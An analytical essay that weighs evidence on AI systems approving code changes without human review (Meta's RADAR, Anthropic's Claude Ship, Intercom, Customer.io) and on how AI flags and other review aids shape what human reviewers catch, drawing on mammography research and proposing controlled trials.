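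Under these rules, the free-delivery change goes to a person because a new pricing rule is not on the safe list. But the list may be less strict than it looks, because Adams and colleagues say the AI reviewer may approve AI-written changes to what a program does if it judges them correct and low-risk. New logging is also on the list, despite the privacy risk.

The 8 out of 10 is the model's own estimate, and it is better understood as a cut-off than as a probability. If it meant an 80% chance that a change is safe, up to one approval in five would be harmful, and Meta's incident figures rule that out. Adams and colleagues don't report whether changes rated 10 cause fewer problems than changes rated 8.

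### Reverts and incidents

Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes one third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents one fiftieth as often. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. Adams and colleagues don't give the number of incidents, but we can estimate it roughly from Meta's earlier incident rate of 0.17%. At that rate, the same number of ordinary changes would have caused about 900 incidents, so RADAR-reviewed changes caused about 18.

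Both rates are per change that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not land. If Meta counted only incidents and reverts from changes that RADAR landed, the incident rate per landed change would be higher, about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, and the revert rate would be a little over half the rate for other changes. If Meta also counted incidents from changes that RADAR passed on to people, the incident rate for unread changes might be lower than 1/50 of the rate for other changes, because the changes passed on were riskier.

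### How much of the gap comes from sorting

RADAR picks changes that look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents than other changes, whatever effect human review has. In the hypothetical organisation, before any review, 12 of the 6,000 low-risk changes (0.2%) and 88 of the other 4,000 (2.2%) are harmful, so the rate is 11 times higher among the other changes.

Meta's earlier test shows the same effect in real data. The half of changes that its best model scored as safest caused 11.5% of the incidents, about one eighth as many as the riskier half. Both halves went through ordinary code review, so the gap came from sorting. RADAR sorts more strictly by adding fixed rules and an AI reviewer, and it favours edits that rarely break anything, such as changes to comments. Sorting alone could therefore produce a ratio of 1 to 50.

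The ratio also depends on how well people review the other changes. The table shows this for the hypothetical organisation, assuming that authors repair and land the changes in which reviewers find a fault:

| Catch rate on the 4,000 | Harmful changes that still land | Rate among the 4,000 | Low-risk rate compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88 | 2.2% | 1 to 11 |
| 40% | 52.8 | 1.3% | 1 to 6.6 |
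| 80% | 17.6 | 0.44% | 1 to 2.2 |

In every row, the same 12 harmful changes are merged without a person reading them. Automatic approval looks best in the organisation whose human reviewers catch nothing, so a company could improve its published ratio by badly reviewing the changes it sends to people.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, so unmeasured differences between the groups could affect the results. They also point out that it can be hard to tell which change caused an incident when several land close together, which may favour RADAR. An engineer choosing between a payments change and an edit to a code comment would reasonably suspect the payments change. She would usually be right, but her mistakes would lower the recorded incident rate of low-risk changes.

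They are also concerned that removing easy changes from the queue may affect how the rest are reviewed. If reviewers use the extra time to read more carefully, fewer incidents will come from human-reviewed changes, and RADAR's ratio will look worse even though the company as a whole has become safer. Adams and colleagues don't report total incidents per 10,000 landed changes before and after RADAR, which would show the combined effect. Even that comparison would not isolate RADAR's contribution, because other things at Meta changed over the same period.

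Meta's results also may not apply to other companies, because Meta has one large codebase, extensive automated tests and staged releases. If a company with weaker tests used the same rules, more of the changes it wrongly rated low-risk could reach customers.

### Would a person have caught the incidents?

A footnote gives more direct evidence on this question than the rates do. Experts examined every incident, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". Adams and colleagues presumably mean that the experts judged that a person reviewing these changes before they landed would not have caught the faults behind any of the recorded incidents.

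That is plausible, because a fault that gets past the tests, the risk score and an AI reviewer may well be hard to see in the edited lines, as with the shop's prices in cents. If true, it would also make triage look better in the hypothetical organisation. If the 40 harmful changes that its reviewers used to stop were all among the 88 riskier ones, leaving the other 12 unread would cause no extra harm.

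But the footnote gives too little detail to be strong evidence. It omits the number of incidents, the standard the experts applied, and whether they knew that RADAR had approved the changes. The experts worked with Meta's system and may have been inclined to defend it. On the other hand, people who already know about a fault usually overestimate how obvious it was, which should have pushed the experts the other way. A better test would mix the same changes with harmless ones, give them to reviewers who don't know the outcomes, and count how many faults they find.

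Even if the experts were right every time, the number of incidents was probably small. With 18 incidents, reviewers who catch 15% of such faults would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. Missing all 18 would be strong evidence against a catch rate of 40%, but not against one of 10%. The footnote also covers only recorded incidents, so it leaves out slower kinds of harm.

### Moving the threshold

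Meta relaxed a risk-score cut-off from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this let RADAR approve more changes without a loss of safety. They report that RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes but don't give the earlier percentage, so the size of the increase is unknown. Their evidence for safety is the same revert and incident figures, one third and one fiftieth, calculated over all 535,290 changes.

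Changes that scored between the 25th and 50th percentiles would best show the effect of Meta's looser cut-off, because they needed human review before it and could skip review afterwards. If their incident rate stayed the same, review was probably adding little protection. If it rose, Meta could estimate how many more incidents the looser cut-off caused. An average over all changes could hide such a rise, particularly if most of the data came from before the cut-off moved.

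Meta also had more than one cut-off, and Adams and colleagues don't say which changes the move affected. They warn that Meta may have altered the AI reviewer or made new kinds of change eligible at about the same time.

### The "330% reduction" in time

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%" compared with human review. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that human-reviewed changes take 330% longer, or 3.3 times as long. If a human-reviewed change takes ten hours to close, one handled by RADAR would take about 2.3 hours on the first reading (a 77% reduction) and 3 hours on the second (a 70% reduction).

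They also report that the median time changes spend waiting for review and under review is 35% lower, which is possible. But simple changes probably get through human review faster too, so part of either saving may come from sending the simpler changes to AI. Adams and colleagues describe their method as similar to "difference in differences", which compares how much two groups change over the same period, but they don't publish the full model. Removing a queue almost certainly saves time, but how much is uncertain.

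### PyTorch and Anthropic

PyTorch (2026), an open-source machine-learning project, announced in May that it would build an open-source version of RADAR. Meta's RADAR excludes open-source code, so its safety record does not cover the kind of code PyTorch's version is meant for.

PyTorch would also consider merging code that nobody has read if a person has reviewed the program that verifies it, although it has no precedent for this. For the free-delivery change, a person might read a short list of order totals and the correct fee for each, while software checks the new code against the list. This would catch the mistake about cents unless the list contained the same mistake. PyTorch would still want an AI reviewer to check such code for security, how well its tests fit in, and whether it follows rules that apply across the codebase.

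Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a commercial system with three parts, in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), Code Review looks for bugs, PR Steward repairs failing tests and responds to review comments, and Claude Approvals approves changes under a policy that the customer writes. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that a change can go from submission to merge without human involvement if the policy allows it and GitHub's automatic merging is on. When Anthropic introduced Code Review earlier that year, it said the tool "won't approve PRs – that's still a human call", according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*.

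Results from one team may not carry over to another, because one customer may let Claude approve only documentation while another lets it approve nearly everything. The approval policy is a file in the codebase, so it belongs on the list of protected areas. Anthropic advises most customers to begin in observe-only mode and warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security holes.

On Anthropic's Claude Code team, the low-risk changes that need no human approval include documentation, wording, internal features, and additions that the team can switch off, according to @IT. Any finding from the AI bug review or the security review blocks a merge until someone fixes it or gives a reason for dismissing it. One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

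*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) explains that the team wants as little human review as possible without more reverts or incidents. From June to September, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would have risen by 20%.

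These figures cover all of the team's changes, not just the ones that AI approved, so they avoid one problem with Meta's. But the mix of changes may have shifted. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes and reverts 20 of them, or 2%. If it later merges another 1,000 changes of the same kind, again with 20 reverts, plus 1,000 small documentation fixes that it never reverts, the share falls to 1%, although the original kind of change is no safer. Other layers of review may also account for some of the improvement, since Anthropic calls Claude's review "one layer of a broader process", according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. The Tech Portal points out that nobody outside the company has checked the figures.

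### Intercom and Customer.io

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, approves more than 19% of its changes with no human reviewer. North reports that on Intercom's backend, the code that runs on its servers, engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-authored code and 5.39% of human-authored code. These rates compare code by who wrote it, and people may have reviewed much of the AI-written code before it was approved. Intercom's developers may also give their agents easier tasks than they take on themselves.

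North also cites Intercom's observation that all of its past outages came from changes that a person had approved. Human approval therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but this isn't evidence that AI approval is safer, because people used to approve every change and still approve most of them, presumably including the riskiest. If AI approved 19% of changes and those were as risky as the rest, there would be about a 35% chance that five outages all came from human-approved changes.

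*How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports that AI approves over 60% of Customer.io's changes, close to the 58% that Vercel merges without a human reviewer. Customer.io's system first measures how complex a change is, then how risky the affected area is, and then considers tests and other safeguards. Documentation, configuration files and minor updates need little evidence for approval. Larger restructuring needs strong evidence, and changes to architecture or infrastructure always go to a person. Treating configuration as routine is questionable, since a one-line setting can stop a service.

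In one case, a developer wrote a background job that needed only a user's ID, activity count and last active date, but the object it sent to an outside service contained the user's full record, including name and email address. The code passed its tests, but the AI system traced the data and sent the change to a person. The catch was useful, and incident labels may not capture this kind of problem, but one success doesn't show how many similar leaks the system would overlook.

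Customer.io had no production incidents in 500 AI-approved changes over three months. If 0.2% of those changes were harmful, as in the hypothetical organisation, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none. With 95% confidence, the result rules out only rates of harmful changes above about 0.6%.

At Customer.io, the median time to merge was 3.5 hours before AI could approve changes and 33 minutes for AI-approved changes afterwards. The earlier figure seems to cover all changes, including difficult ones, so the comparison probably overstates the gain. High-risk changes now take about a day. The company considers this appropriate but doesn't say how long similar changes took before.

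All the results in the table come from the companies themselves, and North relays Intercom's.

| Company | What can skip human approval | Main result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Changes that pass RADAR, plus the output of approved fixed-rule programs | 1/3 the revert rate, 1/50 the incident rate | Changes outside RADAR |
| PyTorch | Not yet settled in May 2026 | Plan only | None |
| Anthropic's Claude Code team | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions it can switch off | Share reverted down by more than 40% | The same team in June |
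| Intercom | More than 19% of changes | 0.53% reverted on the backend | 5.39% for human-written code |
| Customer.io | Over 60% of changes, mostly routine ones | No incidents in 500 changes | None |

### A comparison that would answer the question

To find out what is lost when nobody reads low-risk changes, an organisation would have to compare similar low-risk changes with and without human review. It could have people review a random half of the changes its triage would approve, without telling them that the software considered those changes safe. The two halves would contain the same mix of changes, so a lasting difference in incidents would come from the review. If authors in the other half asked for a review anyway, the organisation should still count their changes in that half, because authors may ask when they are worried.

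Such a trial has to be large because harm is rare. Suppose 0.2% of unread low-risk changes cause harm and review would prevent 40% of those cases, lowering the rate to 0.12%. The hypothetical organisation would need about 39,000 changes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 13 months of low-risk changes.

Meta lands far more changes, but the ones RADAR approves cause far fewer incidents. Assuming the rough incident rate from earlier and the same 40% catch rate, a trial at Meta would need about 2.3 million changes in each half. At RADAR's highest daily rate, the trial would take about ten months. If each review cost $60, as in the hypothetical organisation, it would cost about $140 million.

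An easier method is to compare changes just on either side of the cut-off. When RADAR admits the safest 50% of changes, those at the 49th and 51st percentiles have almost the same predicted risk, but only those at the 49th can skip human review. If the organisation also runs the AI reviewer on changes just above the cut-off, it can limit the comparison to changes that pass the AI review on both sides. This would need a lot of data because so few incidents come from such a narrow band, and the result would apply only to borderline changes. But these are the riskiest changes that can skip human review, so if skipping it does little harm there, it probably does even less among safer changes.

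## Showing the reviewer where to look

By the time triage sends a change to a person, software has already scored and analyzed it, and the results can help the reviewer. The reviewer of the free-delivery change could get a risk score, a summary, a flag on one of its three hunks, a file list with the riskiest file first, or a colleague to share the work. Reviewers have limited attention, so an aid that draws it to one part of a change may leave less for the rest.

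| Aid | What it may improve | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Reviewers slow down on dangerous changes | Where the fault is |
| Summary | Reviewers understand a large change sooner | A gap between what the author intended and what the code does |
| Flagged hunks | Reviewers examine suspect lines closely | Faults in hunks without a flag |
| Reordered file list | Reviewers read the riskiest file first, while fresh | Faults in the last files |
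| Second reviewer | Someone with different knowledge reads the change | How little each has read, if each relies on the other |

### Summaries and the author's intention

Suppose the developer describes her change as "Orders over €50 now ship free". A language model that reads this description along with the code may well repeat it in its summary, since the code seems to match. The reviewer reads the summary, then sees `order_total > 50`, as she expected. A summary based on the code alone might be "Orders with an `order_total` above 50 ship free", which doesn't specify the unit. A tested example, such as "an order of €20 now ships free", would expose the fault, but the software has to run the code to produce one.

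Reviewers also differ in how they use a statement of intent. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed Python files in which some code was labeled "AI-generated" and shown with the instruction that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen used the instruction. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, seven treated it as documentation that explained the code, and two did both. A reviewer who treats the shop's description as documentation is more likely to miss the mistake about cents.

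A well-written description, like a long test plan, is weaker evidence of care now that AI tools can write it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners about AI-written changes for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Respondents were more willing to spend time on a change if it had a limited scope, reasons that fit the project, and evidence beyond passing automated tests. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. Even a clear summary can't provide most of this.

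### Meta's trial of an extra reviewer

In a five-week randomised trial at Meta, Paraspatki and colleagues tested adding a second reviewer to risky changes. They split 15,794 changes ranked among the riskiest 5% into two nearly equal groups. One group went through Meta's usual review. In the other, the system added a reviewer chosen by a recommendation model and warned the author if they tried to land the change without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer. Authors could dismiss the warning by giving a reason, such as an urgent fix.

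| Measure | Difference from usual review |
|---|---|
| Changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Changes that authors abandoned | +13.09% |
| Comments | +6.18% |
| Comments of at least 200 characters | +9% |
| People who commented | +5.63% |
| Versions of each change | +4.89% |
| Time reviewers spent looking at the change | +0.97% |
| Time from publishing to landing | +0.45% |
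| Rejections | No significant difference |

These differences are relative, so if 20% of changes ended below the threshold under usual review, about 22% did with the extra reviewer. Paraspatki and colleagues sometimes call the 0.45% an increase in reviewing time, but the figure covers all the time from publishing a change to landing it, including waiting.

The extra reviewer prompted more discussion and revision with almost no slowdown. But the total time spent looking at changes rose by only 1%, which is surprisingly little for an additional person. Perhaps many of the added reviewers barely read the change, or the original reviewers read less because someone else was going to read it.

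A lower risk score also does not show that incidents fell, as Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge. Developers had a reason to lower the score, since a change that dropped below the threshold no longer needed the extra approval. Some will have removed dangerous code or abandoned a bad idea, but others may only have split the work into smaller changes.

If this trial had counted incidents, it would have detected only a large effect. In Abreu and colleagues' earlier test, about 0.9% of the riskiest 5% of changes caused incidents. At that rate, each group would have had about 70 incidents, and the extra reviewer would have had to prevent about 40% of them for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Meta plans to study longer-term outcomes.

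The trial probably gives no evidence about flags either, because reviewers in both groups apparently saw the review tool's usual warning and highlighted snippets.

### Choosing the extra reviewer

Engineers complained that the recommended reviewer often lacked the right background. Meta had trained the recommendation model to predict who would take any action on a change, to speed up reviews. Paraspatki and colleagues trained a new model to predict a weighted score for each candidate. Experience with the files counts for 25% of the score, the quality and recency of the candidate's comments for 20%, and history with the author for 55%.

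A second trial compared the two models for two weeks on 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%. Every change got an extra reviewer. The reviewers the new model picked commented 9.94% more and approved 7.77% more changes, and the total time spent looking at changes rose by 10.79%. The trial found no significant difference in the total number of comments, the number of rejections, the final risk scores or the time to landing.

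The increase in looking time is encouraging because it suggests that the new reviewers read more of the change. The increase in approvals is harder to interpret, because more than half of the new model's target reflects how closely the candidate has worked with the author. A close colleague may approve more readily because she understands the code or because she trusts its author. Meta would need to know how many faults each kind of reviewer catches.

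### The order of the files

Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so a file's name determines when the reviewer gets to it. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files near the top of the list received more comments.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which 106 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed a change with five files of similar length. They had put one fault in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half the participants. One fault was in a discount rule. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 were supposed to get 10% off, but the code tested for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other was a missing `break` statement, which made the program add a second shipping charge to orders from the UK.

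| Fault | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount rule is statistically significant, but the one for the missing `break` could easily be chance. The paper describes the first result as 64% lower odds (the number of people who found the fault divided by the number who didn't). The detection rate itself fell by about 41%. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Roughly three quarters of them thought position hadn't affected whether they found the faults.

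Evidence from real projects is consistent with this but much weaker. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests and found that the share of files later involved in a bug fix rose from 56.7% for files listed first to 61.5% for those listed thirtieth. Because this measure counts more than half of all files as buggy, it probably includes many faults that have little to do with the change under review. Alphabetical order also tends to group files by type, which could explain part of the difference. The study also found that files with more review comments were no less likely to need a later fix, so the number of comments is a poor measure of how many faults reviewers prevent.

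Putting the riskiest file first seems sensible, and it hides nothing from the reviewer. But it shifts the disadvantage of being last to the files the software rates safest, so faults become harder to find in files it wrongly rates as safe.

### Starting from an AI's review

A full AI review affects attention more than the order of the files does, because it tells the reviewer which lines have problems. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, who completed 72 reviews of small programs such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. The researchers had put 48 faults into the 12 programs, ranging from duplicated code to errors in logic. They compared three conditions, with 24 reviews in each:

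- **No help:** reviewers started from scratch.
- **A real AI review:** reviewers started with comments from GPT-4, which named 42% of the planted faults on average.
- **A perfect review:** reviewers started with comments that named every planted fault, and the researchers said that an AI had written them.

Reviewers without help found a median of 50% of the planted faults. Those who started from the real AI review also found 50%, and most of the faults they found were already in that review. They reported an average of 11.8 problems per review, against 7.7 for reviewers without help, but the additional problems were mostly minor. Reviewers who started from the perfect review usually reported every planted fault. Neither kind of help saved time or made reviewers more confident.

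The reviewers with AI comments kept to the places the AI had marked. Together, those without help commented on 484 different lines, while those with the real AI review commented on 371. One fault the AI missed was in a program that converts numbers, where the code for hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16. Like the shop's 50 instead of 5,000, the line looks normal unless the reviewer checks the number.

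GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably name more of the faults. That would help reviewers with those faults, but they might search even less for the ones it misses. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments.

Developers may not like that order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, with two versions of an AI review tool. One presented its review at the start, and the other answered when the developer asked. Developers generally preferred to see the AI's review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference is weak evidence about which version finds more faults, because few of Fregnan and colleagues' participants noticed that file position affected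 them.

Some hints do not narrow reviewers' attention. Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which reviewers who saw an existing comment about one bug did not overlook other bugs, although the researchers had expected them to look for similar ones and miss the rest. The comment served as a reminder to check for a kind of bug that developers don't usually look for. This result may be compatible with that of Tufano and colleagues. A single comment leaves the review to be done, whereas a list of nine problems, the typical length in their experiment, can look like a finished review.

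### Looking longer and finding more

Eye tracking measures where reviewers look, but not whether they understand the code. Khojah and colleagues showed participants code written entirely by people and switched the "AI-generated" labels between participants, so that the same lines appeared with and without one. Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, on one 25-line passage, but made almost no difference on very short passages.

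The researchers also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between pauses, since short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label had no measurable effect on the length of the jumps, although many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure how many the participants found. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at buggy code tended to find more bugs. The extra time may therefore have helped, but a flag could also make people look longer without helping them find more faults.

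Attention also changes over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews from the first seven months of 2025 by 400 people on GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written changes. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on particular lines fell 22%, from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest. The median time from when a change was opened to when it was reviewed grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably more because of a longer queue than slower reading.

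The researchers think the most likely explanation is habit: reviewers who have approved many sound changes begin to approve without looking closely. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the coding agents also received updates during those months, and better code would lead to both more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers can't separate the two explanations because the data contain no direct measure of code quality.

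A follow-up on the same reviewers, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), weakens the case for habit a little. It confirmed the rise in approvals. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the study found no measurable decline in how varied, specific or actionable the comments were, and their average length stayed at about 17 or 18 words.

Triage could encourage either response. At the hypothetical organisation, 44 of every 45 changes that reach a reviewer are harmless, so a reviewer who approves everything will nearly always be right.

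### When flags help

Whether flags help depends on how many faults they mark and how reviewers treat the rest. Let f be the share of defects that the software flags. Let d_f be the share of flagged defects that reviewers catch, d_u the share of unflagged defects they catch when other hunks carry flags, and d_0 the share of all defects they catch with no flags at all. Flags increase the number of defects caught when

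f × d_f + (1 − f) × d_u > d_0

A defect counts as flagged only if the flag is on the right hunk.

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of flagged defects, 20% of unflagged ones, and 45% of all defects when they review without flags. The table applies these rates to the 88 harmful changes that the hypothetical organisation sends to people each month, assuming one defect in each.

| | 60% of defects flagged | 35% of defects flagged |
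|---|---|---|
| Flagged and caught | 0.60 × 0.8 = 48% | 0.35 × 0.8 = 28% |
| Unflagged and caught | 0.40 × 0.2 = 8% | 0.65 × 0.2 = 13% |
| Total caught with flags | 56% | 41% |
| Total caught without flags | 45% | 45% |
| Harmful changes stopped, out of 88 | 49 instead of 40 | 36 instead of 40 |

The same flags help in one case and do harm in the other, although reviewers behave identically. In the first case the catch rate clears the 45.5% at which triage breaks even, and in the second it doesn't. Rearranging the formula gives the share of defects that the software must flag:

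f > (d_0 − d_u) / (d_f − d_u)

With these rates, the model has to flag 0.25 / 0.6, or about 42%, of the defects to break even. If reviewers kept searching the unflagged code and caught 35% of the defects there, it would have to flag only 22%. An organisation can therefore improve its results by buying a better model, training reviewers to look beyond the flags, or hiding the flags until reviewers have read the change once. Radiologists who read mammograms with computer marks face the same trade-off.

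Tufano and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of d_u. Their AI review named 42% of the planted faults, and reviewers kept between 80% and 90% of its comments. Reviewers found 50% of the faults overall, so if they kept the correct comments at the same rate as the rest, they found only about 21% to 28% of the faults the AI had missed. Those faults may have been harder to find, so the AI review may not have caused the low rate. Testing this would require knowing how often reviewers without help found the same faults.

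It also matters who sees the AI's findings first. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 60 of 100 defects and the author fixes 50 of these before a person looks at the change. Only 10 of the remaining 50 defects have a flag, so f is 20%. At the rates in the example, reviewers with flags would catch 32% of the remaining defects, compared with 45% without them. The AI reviewer has still helped a lot, because 50 defects are gone. But its remaining flags draw attention away from the defects it missed, so the organisation might do better to hide those flags from the human reviewer at first.

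The formula leaves out false alarms. Reviewers who spend time on them have less for everything else, which lowers d_u. After enough false alarms, reviewers may start to ignore correct flags, which lowers d_f. The formula also gives every defect the same weight, so flags that mark many styling faults and few payment faults could pass the test and still increase the organisation's losses.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded defects

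An organisation can't calculate a catch rate from its ordinary reviews, because it doesn't know how many defects its reviewers missed. It can solve this by seeding, which means putting known defects into changes on purpose, as Fregnan and colleagues and Tufano and colleagues did. A trial of flags could run as follows:

1. **Choose realistic defects.** The best source is the organisation's own history, including faults that reviewers caught and faults that reached customers. Engineers put each one into a recent change that is otherwise sound. Tufano and colleagues avoided faults that were very easy to spot, such as those that crash the program.
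2. **Run the real flagging software.** The share of seeded defects that it marks correctly is f. Its false alarms should stay in, because reviewers will face them in practice.
3. **Assign flags at random.** For each seeded change, some reviewers see the flags and others see none. Nobody reviews the same change twice, since they would remember the defect.
4. **Mix in harmless changes.** Reviewers who find a fault in every change will search harder than usual, including outside the flags, and the results will look too good.
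5. **Decide what counts as a catch.** Fregnan and colleagues required a comment that was close to the defect and clearly described it. A vague comment such as "please double-check this" wouldn't count. The person judging the comments should not know whether the reviewer saw flags.
6. **Calculate the rates.** Reviews without flags give d_0. Reviews with flags give d_f and d_u.

It also helps to calculate how often reviewers without flags catch the defects the software would have marked, and separately how often they catch the ones it would have missed. If reviewers without flags catch 40% of the missed defects and reviewers with flags catch 20%, the flags are drawing attention away from those defects. If both groups catch 20%, the defects are just hard to see.

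To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 56%, the organisation would need about 320 seeded reviews in each group. Detecting a smaller change, a fall from 45% to 41%, would take about 2,400 in each, so a small trial could easily miss the harm in the second column of the table. Both figures should be higher if a few reviewers do most of the reviews, because their individual habits would affect the result.

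At $60 each, 640 reviews of seeded changes would cost about $38,000, plus the cost of reviewing the harmless changes mixed in with them. Placing the seeded changes in the normal queue avoids that second cost, because reviewers would be reading the harmless ones anyway. If the hypothetical organisation spread the 640 reviews over four months, it would add 160 a month to the 4,000 that people already do. About one change in 17 would then be harmful instead of one in 45, so reviewers might become slightly more alert than usual.

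Seeding defective changes into the live queue is risky because a reviewer may approve one. The software has to prevent these changes from landing whatever the reviewer decides, and should reveal the defect as soon as the review ends. The organisation should also tell its engineers beforehand that some changes will be tests, and should not use the results to rate individuals. Reviewers who fear a bad score may start objecting to everything, which would raise the measured catch rate without improving how well they read code.

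## What readers miss when software marks the suspect places: evidence from mammography

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer have worked with software flags since the late 1990s, and researchers have measured how the flags affect what radiologists find. A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and screening programmes give one to apparently healthy women every year or two to find cancers early. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved software that marks suspicious places on these images and leaves the radiologist to decide whether each mark matters. The radiologist's job resembles a code reviewer's because both are experts working through a long queue where almost everything is harmless, while software flags particular spots.

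Researchers can also find out what radiologists missed, because cancer registries record later diagnoses. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. Counting these lets researchers calculate sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists catch, which corresponds to the catch rate in code review. Specificity is the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly clear.

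However, interval cancers are an imperfect measure of mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 37 cases (31%), so most of the others were probably impossible to catch.

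### Results in American clinics

NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) describes Joshua Fenton and colleagues' study of 222,135 women at 43 clinics, seven of which installed marking software between 1998 and 2002. With the software, radiologists called back 32% more women for further tests, and 20% more women had a biopsy. The software had no clear effect on early detection. For every real cancer that it marked, radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks.

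The software was new in those years, and radiologists were still learning to use it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. It also looked separately at the 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with the software's marks and some without.

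| | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| All radiologists: sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| All radiologists: specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| The 107 who worked both ways: sensitivity | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| The 107 who worked both ways: specificity | 90.7% | 89.6% |

Across all radiologists, the marks made no significant difference. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software didn't change this. Among the 107 who read both with and without marks, sensitivity was significantly lower with them. This result is more worrying because it compares radiologists with themselves. But the 107 read only 45,990 mammograms without marks, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's average rate. Some also worked with marks at one site and without them at another, where the patients may have differed. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result.

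*Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues, 2008) contrasts Fenton's findings with a more favourable study by Gromet of 231,221 mammograms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, including 31 from women who later had interval cancers. They identified the cancer in 32% of readings without marks and 42% with them, but their false-alarm rate also rose, from 17% to 24%. In that study, the marks may mostly have made radiologists more willing to call women back, which they could have done without software.

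American clinics adopted the software long before these questions were settled. In 2002, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for using the software, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms.

### Searching less where nothing is marked

An average can hide a gain on marked cancers and a loss on unmarked ones. To separate the two, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled 60 cases on which the software performed unusually badly (*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, 2004). Thirty were cancers, of which the software had marked 10 correctly, 11 only in the wrong place, and 9 not at all. Twenty British film readers saw the cases with the marks, and 19 others later saw the same cases without them.

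| Cancers | Caught by readers with marks | Caught by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| No marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All (30) | 52% | 68% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. With those six excluded, readers still caught far fewer of the unmarked cancers when they had the software (33%) than when they didn't (54%).

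The researchers designed the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results, and they couldn't assign readers at random. The first group also did nine percentage points worse on cancers the software marked correctly, though that difference could be due to chance. If it reflects a general difference between the groups, subtracting it leaves about 16 of the 25 points lost on unmarked cancers to attribute to the software. Half the cases were cancers, far more than readers normally see, but this was true for both groups.

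Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks. Or they may have noticed something suspicious and then dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Similarly, a code reviewer might skim past the shop's 50, or she might wonder about the units but decide the AI reviewer would have caught a mistake like that.

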